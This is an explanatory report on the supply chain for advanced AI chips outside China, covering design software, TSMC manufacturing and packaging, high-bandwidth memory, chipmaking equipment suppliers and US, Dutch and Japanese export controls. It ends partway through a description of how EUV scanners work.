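# Supply chains for advanced AI hardware outside China and the countries that control them

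## What goes into an AI chip, and what is an export control?

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, and companies normally install them by the thousand in data centres. No country makes one alone. American firms design most of them and a Taiwanese firm manufactures them. South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and the factories use machines and materials from the Netherlands, Japan, the United States and, for some of the measuring equipment, Israel. Since October 2022 the United States has used this dependence to try to keep advanced chips, and the means of making them, away from China, and the Netherlands and Japan have added their own controls. How much power these governments have depends on how the chips are made and on what export law allows.

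### From design to server

Rubin, a current chip from the American company NVIDIA, passes through every stage of the supply chain. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of processor that was first used for video games and does many simple calculations at once. NVIDIA says it has 336 billion transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing, spread over two pieces of silicon called dies.

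Making a chip starts with design. Engineers describe what the circuit should do, then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to simulate it, check it for errors and turn it into a physical layout. They also license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores, from other companies. Engineers need the software because nobody could place 336 billion transistors by hand, and an error that isn't caught before manufacturing can delay a chip by months. Switching to different EDA software is hard because, as Marciniak (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, a design team has to qualify its tools, circuit libraries, skills and the factory's process specifications together. Qualifying something means testing it until a manufacturer will trust it in production.

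NVIDIA has no chip factory. It sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Rubin comes off a 3-nanometre process at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. (The "3-nanometre" label is a trade name for a generation of manufacturing and does not give the width of any part of the chip.)

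The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc that a supplier has sliced from a crystal of extremely pure silicon. The hard part is making the crystal pure enough, since stray atoms in it can spoil the circuits above them. The foundry then builds the circuits in layers, repeating a cycle of steps for each one. Deposition machines first lay down a film of material, often only nanometres thick, which must be even across the whole disc. Lithography then prints a pattern on it. One machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, and a second, the scanner, projects the circuit onto it from a patterned plate called a photomask. Etching tools carve that pattern into the film without damaging what lies beneath, and cleaning tools remove the residue. Marciniak, drawing on the OECD, gives a total of more than a thousand process steps, with as many as 500 specialised chemicals for some circuits.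 Each step has to be extremely reliable, because if each of a thousand steps succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent of wafers would come through unharmed.

Lithography sets the limit on how fine the pattern can be. The smallest line that a scanner can print in one exposure is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by the numerical aperture of its optics, a measure of how wide a cone of light they collect. Two kinds of scanner matter for advanced chips:

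- **Immersion DUV lithography** uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and passes it through a film of water, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. The ratio is roughly 143.
- **EUV lithography** uses extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres. The standard machines have an aperture of 0.33, for a ratio of about 41.

An EUV scanner prints lines about three and a half times finer in a single exposure than an immersion scanner does. It is also far harder to build, because glass and even air absorb light of this wavelength, so the light has to be directed by mirrors through a vacuum. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's guide to the supply chain published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, describes EUV scanners as necessary for mass-producing the most advanced processors, and immersion machines as the only other lithography tools that can mass-produce chips close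 to that level. To make such chips with immersion machines, foundries expose the same layer several times with shifted patterns, which takes longer and leaves more room for error.

A scanner can also expose only a limited area at once. Each Rubin die measures around 800 square millimetres, about the largest anyone can manufacture, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). NVIDIA could not make a bigger die, so it joined two together.

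The factory checks its work throughout the sequence. Metrology means measuring features, such as the width of a line or the thickness of a film, and inspection means looking for defects. Both have to find errors of a few nanometres on a disc 30 centimetres across without holding up production. A factory without them learns of a fault in an early layer only when the finished chips fail, after weeks of further processing.

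The processor also needs memory that can supply data quickly enough. A model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, sit in memory, and the processor has to fetch them again for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor, where a very wide connection can carry the data a very short distance. Rubin has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM in stacks of twelve dies and can read it at up to 22 terabytes a second. At that speed, reading all of it once takes about 13 milliseconds, so a model that filled the memory and needed all of it for each token could produce at most about 76 tokens a second in a single stream of text, however fast the processor calculated. Partly for this reason, many large models use only some of their weights for each token. HBM is hard to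 make because the maker has to thin, align and vertically connect the dies, and one bad die can ruin a stack.

Advanced packaging places the processor dies and memory stacks close together in one unit and connects them with wiring much denser than a circuit board could hold. It used to be a cheap final step, but Marciniak notes that it now determines the whole unit's bandwidth, power use and heat, as well as how many units work, and that a mistake wastes several expensive parts at once. Packaging may already be limiting chip design. Rubin's successor was rumoured to have four processor dies, but TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that it will stay at two. Those reports rely on unnamed sources, so the claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

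Technicians test dies while they are still on the wafer, so that nobody packages a defective processor with good memory, and test the complete unit after packaging. It is difficult to exercise billions of transistors at full speed and temperature quickly enough for factory production. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists outside companies for the wafers, memory, assembly and testing, which means that NVIDIA depends on others for nearly every physical step.

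A packaged chip still cannot train a large model by itself. The finished product is a liquid-cooled rack, which NVIDIA lists as in full production. It holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 conventional processors that move data and schedule the work. Switches let each GPU exchange data with the others at 3.6 terabytes a second, by NVIDIA's figures, so the 72 GPUs can work as one very large accelerator. Other networking chips connect the racks. Slow links would leave expensive processors idle, and a shortage of switches, optical parts or cooling can delay a data centre whose GPUs have already arrived.

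### What makes a supplier a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that their refusal to sell would stop or badly delay a buyer. Three tests help identify one: how many firms can supply the item, how long a replacement would take, and which government has legal power over the supplier. Marciniak argues that chokepoint power depends on switching costs, qualification periods, inventories and the time needed to build new capacity, as well as on market share. Inventories matter because a buyer with two years of stock has two years to find another source.

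A large market share does not always allow a country to cut off supply. In the data Lin uses, from about 2021, Japan has 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, which hold and move wafers during production. But these machines are relatively simple, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make them. If Japan refused to sell them to China, Chinese factories would face some cost and delay, but domestic suppliers could probably then expand.

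*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain concentration, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 per cent. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, so a pure monopoly scores 10,000. TSMC's share alone contributes 8,100. The same calculation, using countries instead of firms, gives 7,744 for Japan's 88 per cent share of wafer handlers. The two scores are close, but neither measures how quickly another supplier could do the job, which is the difference that matters to a government.

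EUV scanners pass the first two tests. Only the Dutch company ASML builds them, and it and its suppliers took roughly two decades to bring the technology into production. The legal test determines who can use that position. The Dutch government licenses exports from the Netherlands, so an American official who wants to stop a sale needs either Dutch agreement or a basis in American law. The US government claims such a basis under its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign goods made with US technology, software or equipment, but the claim is contested.

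Any of these answers can change, because a refusal to sell gives the buyer a strong reason to pay for a substitute, even a poor one.

### How export licensing works

An export control is a legal rule that requires a company to get a licence from its government before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Advanced chips and chipmaking machines generally fall under the rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides on licence applications. A paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, sorts the American controls by what triggers them (*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*).

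A list-based control depends on the item. The Commerce Control List describes products by their technical properties and gives each a code; the exporter finds the code and checks whether the destination requires a licence. For AI chips the main property is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing power, but the speed of a chip's memory and of its connections to other chips also count. Thresholds like these give companies a reason to design products that fall just below them. After the first rules of October 2022, NVIDIA sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that BIS judged to have "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS tightened the thresholds a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of those chips, the H800.

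An end-user control depends on who the buyer is. Exporters need a licence to supply any company, institution or individual facility on BIS's Entity List, which includes Huawei. This works well against known buyers but does little about firms that BIS has not yet listed.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item, and it can cover goods that appear on no list. The United States used these controls only for weapons of mass destruction until October 2022, when BIS extended them to the production of advanced chips in China. The original definition of advanced chips covered processors at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below and storage memory (NAND) with at least 128 layers. BIS has since revised it twice. An ordinary pump may therefore need a licence if it is going to a factory that makes these chips, and the exporter is responsible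 for finding out what the buyer's factory makes.

Governments can apply these controls to named companies or factories, or to every buyer in a country. Under the second kind, called a countrywide control, officials don't have to tell one Chinese factory from another.

Chip factories also need servicing for equipment they have already installed, including repairs, spare parts, calibration and software updates. Marciniak counts service engineers and continual process adjustment among the things a production line cannot run without. A control on servicing therefore affects machines that a factory bought years ago, when the sale was legal. The usual rules for goods cover spare parts, but an engineer's visit is an activity, so controlling it requires a separate legal instrument. The United States controls such activities through what CSIS calls services controls. Since October 2022, American citizens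 and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when no American product is involved.

An export that requires a licence can go ahead if officials approve it, and the rule normally also tells them how to judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows why its case deserves an exception. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer. A presumption of denial stops most trade in practice, if only because few companies will build a product for a market on the chance of an exception. But it still lets a government permit a particular sale without rewriting the rule.

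NVIDIA's annual report shows how export licensing affects a seller. In April 2025 the US government told the company that its H20 chip now required a licence for China, and NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In August officials granted licences for certain Chinese customers, which brought in about $60 million. A licence granted in February 2026 allowed small amounts of a stronger chip, the H200, provided that each one first passed through the United States for inspection and incurred a 25 per cent import tariff there. When the report came out, NVIDIA had earned nothing under that licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in, since an importing country can block goods even when the seller has an export licence.

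### Supplier groups and consensus

If one government refuses a sale and another country's firm makes it instead, the first country loses business and the buyer still gets the goods. To prevent this, governments of supplying countries form supplier groups, which agree on what to control and on what terms to sell. The best known is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 governments set common guidelines for nuclear exports; others cover missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, successor to the Western committee that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, keeps common lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods, including some chip technology. These groups do not issue licences. Each member writes the agreed list into its own law and decides licence applications itself, so two members may treat the same machine differently.

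They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. This slows Wassenaar down. Members can usually add items only once a year, and CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. CSIS considers agreement on anything with geopolitical weight out of reach because Russia is a member. Russia's departure would not solve the whole problem, because Wassenaar's founding document also rules out measures against any particular state or group of states, and the American chip controls are aimed at China. Some members have instead begun to coordinate informally outside the arrangement, an approach nicknamed "Wassenaar minus one".

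The consensus rule lets a government join without fear that its competitors will outvote it and close its industry's markets. A country whose leading exporter is also a chokepoint in the supply chain might not join without that assurance.

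## What do the United States, Taiwan and South Korea contribute to the chips?

Companies in these three countries have high market shares in chip design, manufacturing, packaging and memory. But the figures people cite measure different things, and some suppliers would be much easier to replace than others.

### Chip design and design software

NVIDIA has more than 80 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to *Concentration risks in the global AI supply chain* (2026), a report by the credit insurer Atradius. Atradius does not say whether it counts revenue or units. The figure covers only GPUs, so it leaves out Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, processors that do much the same job and that those companies design for their own data centres.

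Epoch AI, a research institute, avoids this problem by estimating how much of the world's supply of chip components each designer uses. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon together took over 90 per cent of the world's HBM in 2025, measured by value, and over 90 per cent of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's main method of advanced packaging. All other designers of AI chips, including Chinese companies, shared the rest. These percentages are rough because Epoch AI infers the number of chips from revenue and assumed prices. Its quarterly series puts the four companies' share of CoWoS capacity at 80 to 85 per cent after TSMC expanded during 2025.

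A country that loses access to NVIDIA's chips can still design its own. In Lin's data, companies in China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries have meaningful shares of the market for designing logic chips, the kind that process data. Their chips might well be slower, and programmers would have to adapt code written for NVIDIA's CUDA software, but design does not depend on a machine that only one company builds. Finding a manufacturer is harder. The legal test favours the US government because all four leading designers have their headquarters in the United States, although NVIDIA does some of its design work in Israel. The government can therefore deny a buyer the best chips now on sale.

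Design software has fewer suppliers. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and the third large supplier, Siemens EDA, began as an American business but now has a German owner. Lin puts the American share of the market at 96 per cent, presumably counting Siemens EDA as American, but the data are about five years old. Replacing the software is slow because it requires requalification. But software is easy to copy, and a company that already has it can probably keep using it until a foundry introduces a process that the old version doesn't support. Lin argues that design may be difficult to control over the long term because software and licensed circuit blocks are easier to transfer than machines. The United States has only 52 per cent of the market for licensed blocks. Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner, has another 43 per cent, so a buyer refused by American firms alone would still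 have a good alternative.

### Foundries and packaging

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's manufacturing on advanced processes, meaning the 3- to 5-nanometre generations that current AI chips use. This is a narrower claim than the common one that Taiwan makes 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips. Epoch AI uses the share, which is an assumed figure rather than a measured one, to estimate the world's wafer output on these processes from TSMC's. The share could be quite different under a wider definition of "advanced", or if it were based on revenue instead of wafers.

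The figure also covers advanced chips that aren't used for AI. Epoch AI estimates that foundries made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for 2025's chips. NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12 per cent of them, or roughly 400,000, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. TSMC's share of AI chips alone is probably above 90 per cent, because it makes the main processors for all four companies. Taiwan's share of advanced wafers is slightly lower than TSMC's, because TSMC also has a factory in Arizona.

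Lin counts only two other companies, Samsung and Intel, among the leading-edge manufacturers, so on Epoch AI's figure they produce about a tenth of the output between them. South Korea's contribution to logic chips is Samsung's foundry, which already has EUV scanners. A designer that TSMC turned away could take its work there, but it would have to redo the physical layout for Samsung's process, and Samsung could absorb only a fraction of TSMC's orders.

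Building a real substitute would take much longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei told investors that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and bring it to full output. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from waiting for a rival, but TSMC's record supports his estimate. The company announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and reached volume production there more than four years later, in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), even though it already knew the process.

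TSMC therefore passes the first two chokepoint tests about as clearly as any company apart from ASML. The third is more complicated because Taiwan's government licenses exports from the island, and the US government claims authority over many of the same chips under its foreign direct product rule. Refusing to supply American customers would also be expensive for TSMC. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips and server processors, brought in 66 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

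TSMC's lead may be easier to challenge in packaging. Its CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) packaging uses a thin layer of silicon for the wiring between processor and memory. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry estimates, which rise almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. By contrast, TSMC told investors in October 2026 that its overall production capacity has historically grown by less than 10 per cent a year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). If TSMC can add packaging lines so much faster than wafer capacity, a well-funded competitor with the right engineers might also be able to add them in less than five years.

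Intel sells EMIB, a rival to TSMC's CoWoS, and Wei accepted in October that other companies' offers can be competitive on cost in some cases, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). TSMC mass-produces packages with five times the area that a scanner can expose at once, and Wei said he knew of no other company that could do so, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. A rival might therefore win orders for smaller products well before it could package the biggest AI chips. TSMC has 100 per cent of CoWoS by definition, but its share of "advanced packaging" depends heavily on whether the figure includes simpler methods.

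Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta also assemble many of the servers that hold the finished chips. Trade statistics only indirectly indicate how many. Atradius found that Taiwan accounts for a very large share of world exports under the customs code in which it records AI GPUs, and that most of these exports go to the United States. But American customs officials record the same goods under a different code, and the number of GPUs exported doesn't show how many servers were assembled. Assembly is unlikely to be a chokepoint. Liquid-cooled racks take skill to build, but firms in several countries can build them, and their factories cost much less and open much sooner than a foundry.

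### High-bandwidth memory

Three companies make the HBM in leading AI chips: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The total comes to 101, presumably because of rounding.)

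Which of the two Korean companies leads depends on the measure. The investment firm Bernstein estimated from South Korean export statistics that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The bank UBS forecasts that Samsung will ship 41 per cent of HBM in 2027 and SK Hynix 39 per cent, measured in bits. For NVIDIA's Rubin chips alone, early supply-chain estimates give SK Hynix 60 to 70 per cent of the orders (techsoda, 2026, *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*). These figures can all be right, because they measure revenue, bits shipped and one customer's orders. The order of the two companies matters a great deal to investors but hardly at all to a government, because Seoul has authority over both, and together they have 80 per cent or slightly more of the market by either revenue or bits.

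A new supplier, with much less experience, would probably need years to replace them. Even SK Hynix, the market leader, had trouble with HBM4, the newest generation. It struggled to align the memory's data signals, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's analysis in 권's report.

Ordinary working memory, or DRAM, is less concentrated. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives the research firm Counterpoint's revenue shares as 38 per cent for Samsung, 29 for SK Hynix, 21 for Micron and 9 for CXMT, a Chinese company. Making DRAM dies is a necessary step towards making HBM, but it is not enough to produce a competitive HBM product. Counterpoint thought CXMT's share could fall as the Korean companies began to ship HBM4.

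If South Korea refused to sell, a buyer would be left with Micron, which has less than a fifth of the market by revenue and no large reserve of unsold memory. Washington has direct authority over Micron because the company is based in the United States, although Micron makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. South Korea is also constrained, since both Korean suppliers run memory factories in China and have already had to follow American rules on their exports. According to Epoch AI, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls largely closed that market. Purchases on that scale let a buyer delay the effect of a refusal, perhaps by many months.

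### Why memory and packaging limit output

An AI chip needs a processor die, HBM and packaging, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips can be finished. To double their output in 2025, the four American designers would have needed about 24 per cent of the world's advanced wafers instead of 12, and they could have got many of these by outbidding phone makers. But they would also have needed more than 180 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity. Hardly anyone else buys either, so the designers could gain little by outbidding others and had to wait for their suppliers to build more capacity.

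According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC expanded packaging capacity, memory became scarcer, partly because each new chip uses more of it. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and its later B300 has 288. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 per cent of the four designers' spending on components at the start of 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025, while the processor dies stayed at 13 to 14 per cent. Memory makers can also use their production lines for other products. When its HBM4 was delayed, SK Hynix switched some capacity to ordinary DRAM, which was also selling well.

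The shortage continued into late 2026. SK Hynix said in October that demand for HBM was twice what it could deliver, and that customers had booked all its announced HBM and DRAM capacity until 2029, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). These are a seller's claims. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports a more modest one from the same results, that long-term contracts with 14 large customers cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Some of the bookings may be less binding than contracts. The company's accounts are better evidence of the shortage. Its average DRAM price rose by more than 25 per cent in a single quarter, and operating profit was 80 per cent of revenue. Buyers would be unlikely to pay such prices if they could buy elsewhere.

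Wafers, which were in comfortable supply in 2025, have become scarce as well. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, for which AI companies have to compete with phone makers. According to 박, TSMC said in October that demand exceeded supply even after it had checked its customers' finances and access to electricity, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Demand for CoWoS also remained strong, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

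The shortage probably makes export controls less costly for memory companies. A company with twice as many orders as it can fill can turn a customer away and sell the same memory to someone else, whereas in a slack market it would lose the sale. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until at least 2030. If it ended sooner, the companies would have a stronger reason to lobby against the controls.

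### How much production has moved to the United States

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona on ten chip factories (fabs), two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). One of the ten fabs is in volume production. AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors from there, and Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, according to tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). These figures don't show how many AI processors the fab can make, because chips differ greatly in size and neither product is an AI accelerator.

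The remaining sites range from a nearly finished fab to buildings that are only planned. The schedule below draws on *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (The Korea Times, 2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026), and *川普盛讚魏哲家「大人物」 台積電2650億美元布局曝最新進度* (PeopleNews, 2026).

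| TSMC site in Arizona | Process | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 | IBTimes UK |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building complete; volume production planned for the third quarter of 2027 | The Korea Times |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16, its successor | Under construction; first equipment due in September 2027, volume production by the end of the decade | Chen; tradingcenter.it |
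| Fourth fab | 2 nm or below | Early construction | PeopleNews |
| Fifth fab | 2 nm or below | Ground-breaking on 4 December 2026 | tradingcenter.it |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction; opening planned by 2029 | Brown; PeopleNews |
| Five more fabs, second packaging plant | 2 nm or below; advanced packaging | Announced | Arizona Commerce Authority |

The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have around 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below when all the announced fabs are finished. There is no completion date, and Wei told investors in July that the schedule for the latest expansion would depend on the market. TSMC is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan. It may build a $22.6 billion fab in Texas if it gets a property tax reduction, and it is discussing using space in Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip complex there, but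 it has not committed to either.

The Korean projects would move less production to the United States. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025 for chips that Samsung is to make at its new foundry in Taylor, Texas. The contract is good evidence of demand, but not of volume production. SK Hynix announced a nearly $4 billion plant in Indiana in 2024, according to EnkiAI's *AI Supply Chain Meltdown 2026* (2026), a software vendor's market analysis and therefore a weak source. The plan covers packaging and research for AI memory, so the DRAM dies would still have to come from elsewhere, presumably South Korea.

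Chips shipped abroad from Arizona are ordinary American exports, so Washington can license them without relying on the foreign direct product rule. Making chips in Arizona also weakens Taiwan's hold over American buyers somewhat, because the United States would keep some production if a blockade, an earthquake or a decision by Taiwan's government stopped shipments from Taiwan.

Dependence on Taiwan will remain considerable for some years. AI processors made at TSMC's Arizona fabs will generally have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging until the company's Arizona packaging plant opens. They will need Korean or Micron memory wherever TSMC packages them. Arizona also receives each new process late. TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometres in Taiwan at the end of 2025, and may not reach it in Arizona until the end of the decade. A buyer in a third country would gain very little from the new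 factories, because it would still be dealing with the same company and would now need the American government's permission for anything made in Arizona.

Chip factories in Arizona and Taiwan need the same machines and must order them from the same few suppliers. In July 2026 TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, because it prepares capacity with its toolmakers well in advance. By October it was describing the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight.

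## Who makes the machines and materials that chip factories need?

Companies spent $135.1 billion on chipmaking equipment worldwide in 2025, 15 per cent more than the year before, according to the industry association SEMI (2026). TechInsights' *Solid CSUB Rebound* (2025) lists the five leading suppliers of wafer-processing machines: ASML in the Netherlands, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The American companies cover the most steps, while ASML covers few but is the only company that sells EUV scanners. Japan is also strong in materials, which factories have to keep buying as they use them up.

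### Market shares for each step

Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the American share of all chipmaking equipment at 47 per cent. Shares for individual steps are a better guide to a country's power over a factory than this total, because extra etching tools can't make up for a missing scanner. Most of the shares below come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which calculated them from companies' 2024 revenue. The others are older figures from Lin's guide, which may date from 2019 rather than 2021, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*.

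| Step | Main companies | Share of sales by country | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | CSET |
| Resist coating | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Japan 96% | Lin |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research; Tokyo Electron, Kokusai; ASM International | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | CSET |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials; Tokyo Electron, Hitachi | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | CSET |
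| Wet etching and cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron; Lam Research | Japan 72%, United States 16% | Lin |
| Polishing | Applied Materials | United States 60% | CSET |

The Emerging Technology Observatory assigns each company's sales to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, wherever the factory is. A light source made in San Diego counts as Dutch once ASML sells it inside a scanner. Mattson Technology is based in the United States, but CSET counts its sales as Chinese because the Chinese investor Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016. Lin's older data list Mattson among the American companies with 90 per cent of the market for rapid thermal processing tools, which heat wafers for a few seconds. At least part of that share belongs to a company that the US government has since put on its Entity List.

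ASML's share of lithography revenue understates its importance for AI chips. It has a monopoly on EUV machines and, in Lin's data, makes 91 per cent of immersion scanners, while Nikon makes the other 9 per cent. Nikon has a larger share, 43 per cent, of "dry" scanners, an older type that doesn't use a film of water. Canon sells even older types. A leading-edge factory needs both EUV and DUV machines, because manufacturers use EUV only for the finest layers and print most of the others with DUV. Nikon's small share of immersion scanners matters because Japan would be the only other source for a buyer that the Netherlands refused.

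Each scanner stands next to a machine called a track, which coats the wafer with photoresist (the light-sensitive layer), bakes it, and develops the pattern after exposure. Companies in Germany, China and South Korea make simpler tracks, but Lin found that only two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Screen, make the ones for advanced lithography. Factories that use EUV scanners, ASML's most advanced product, therefore depend on Japanese tracks, and Tokyo Electron says it supplies nearly all of them.

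Factories need several kinds of deposition machine, which the table combines into one market. American companies have 78 per cent of the market for chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react on the wafer and leave a film behind. They have 86 per cent for physical vapour deposition, which knocks atoms off a solid target so that they land on the wafer. The Netherlands' 11 per cent of the whole deposition market comes largely from ASM International, which specialises in atomic layer deposition. This method builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, and the most advanced chips require it. Chinese companies have less than 1 per cent of the market for atomic layer deposition, compared with 10 per cent for physical vapour deposition.

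Etching divides in a similar way. Most fine etching is dry, which means it is done with plasma. In Lin's data, Applied Materials and Lam Research together had 84 per cent of sales of tools for etching conductive materials. For insulating materials, Tokyo Electron had 60 per cent and Lam Research had 36. A factory that lost either American or Japanese tools would have trouble, since a machine for one type of material can't simply be used on the other.

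In October 2022 U.S. officials listed 11 types of advanced American chipmaking equipment for which they knew of no foreign substitute, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. CSIS thinks Dutch and Japanese companies had the skills to develop rival products but little reason to, because development would cost billions or tens of billions of dollars and the American companies already had the customers. It estimates that China would need decades to replace the machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. A year or two seems optimistic for projects of that size. But even if the work took five years, an American refusal to sell the machines would achieve much less without Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

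### Inspection, packaging and testing

By most estimates, KLA has more than half of the market for inspection and metrology machines. Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, ASML and several Israeli firms also sell them. Optical machines are fast enough to check wafers during production, while electron-beam machines can find smaller defects but take longer. ASML's newest electron-beam machine uses 25 beams, which the company says makes it ten times as fast as a single-beam machine.

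The Japanese company Lasertec has a small but important part of this market as the only seller of machines that inspect finished EUV photomasks with EUV light. The scanner prints a mask's defects on every chip, and some defects in EUV masks lie beneath the surface and show up only under that light. Manufacturers can also check masks with electron beams or by printing and inspecting test wafers, so losing Lasertec's machines would probably mean more defects and slower work rather than a complete stop.

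Packaging needs its own machines. Making a stack of high-bandwidth memory requires grinding each wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and cutting it into dies without cracking them. Disco, another Japanese company, makes most of the grinders and saws. Hanmi, in South Korea, is the best-known supplier of the bonders that join the memory dies with heat and pressure. BESI, in the Netherlands, leads in hybrid bonding, a newer method that joins the copper contacts of two dies directly, without solder. In Lin's data, Austria's EV Group had 83 per cent of the market for machines that align and bond whole wafers.

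CSET gives the United States 65 per cent of the market for "advanced packaging tools", but it counts only the deposition, etching and similar machines that packaging plants use. The figure excludes bonders, which Hanmi and BESI make. Bonder suppliers seem easier to replace than scanner suppliers. SK Hynix relied on Hanmi for years, then began ordering from a second Korean company, Hanwha Semitech, in 2025.

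Two companies, Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States, make most of the machines that test complex processors. The difficulty of testing varies greatly with the type of chip. Chinese companies have 69 per cent of the market for machines that test simple components, but only 5 per cent of the market for those that test whole systems on a chip.

### How an EUV scanner works

An EUV scanner makes its light from molten tin. A nozzle shoots 50,000 tiny droplets a second through a vacuum, and a laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second, much stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off light at the required wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The tin reaches about 220,000 degrees Celsius, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a blog post by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security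 Institute who interviewed former American and Dutch officials.

A curved mirror collects the light and directs it into the scanner. An ordinary mirror would absorb most of the light, so each of the main mirrors is coated with dozens of pairs of thin layers, usually of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects only a little light, but each pair is about 7 nanometres thick, roughly half the wavelength, so the weak reflections reinforce one another.

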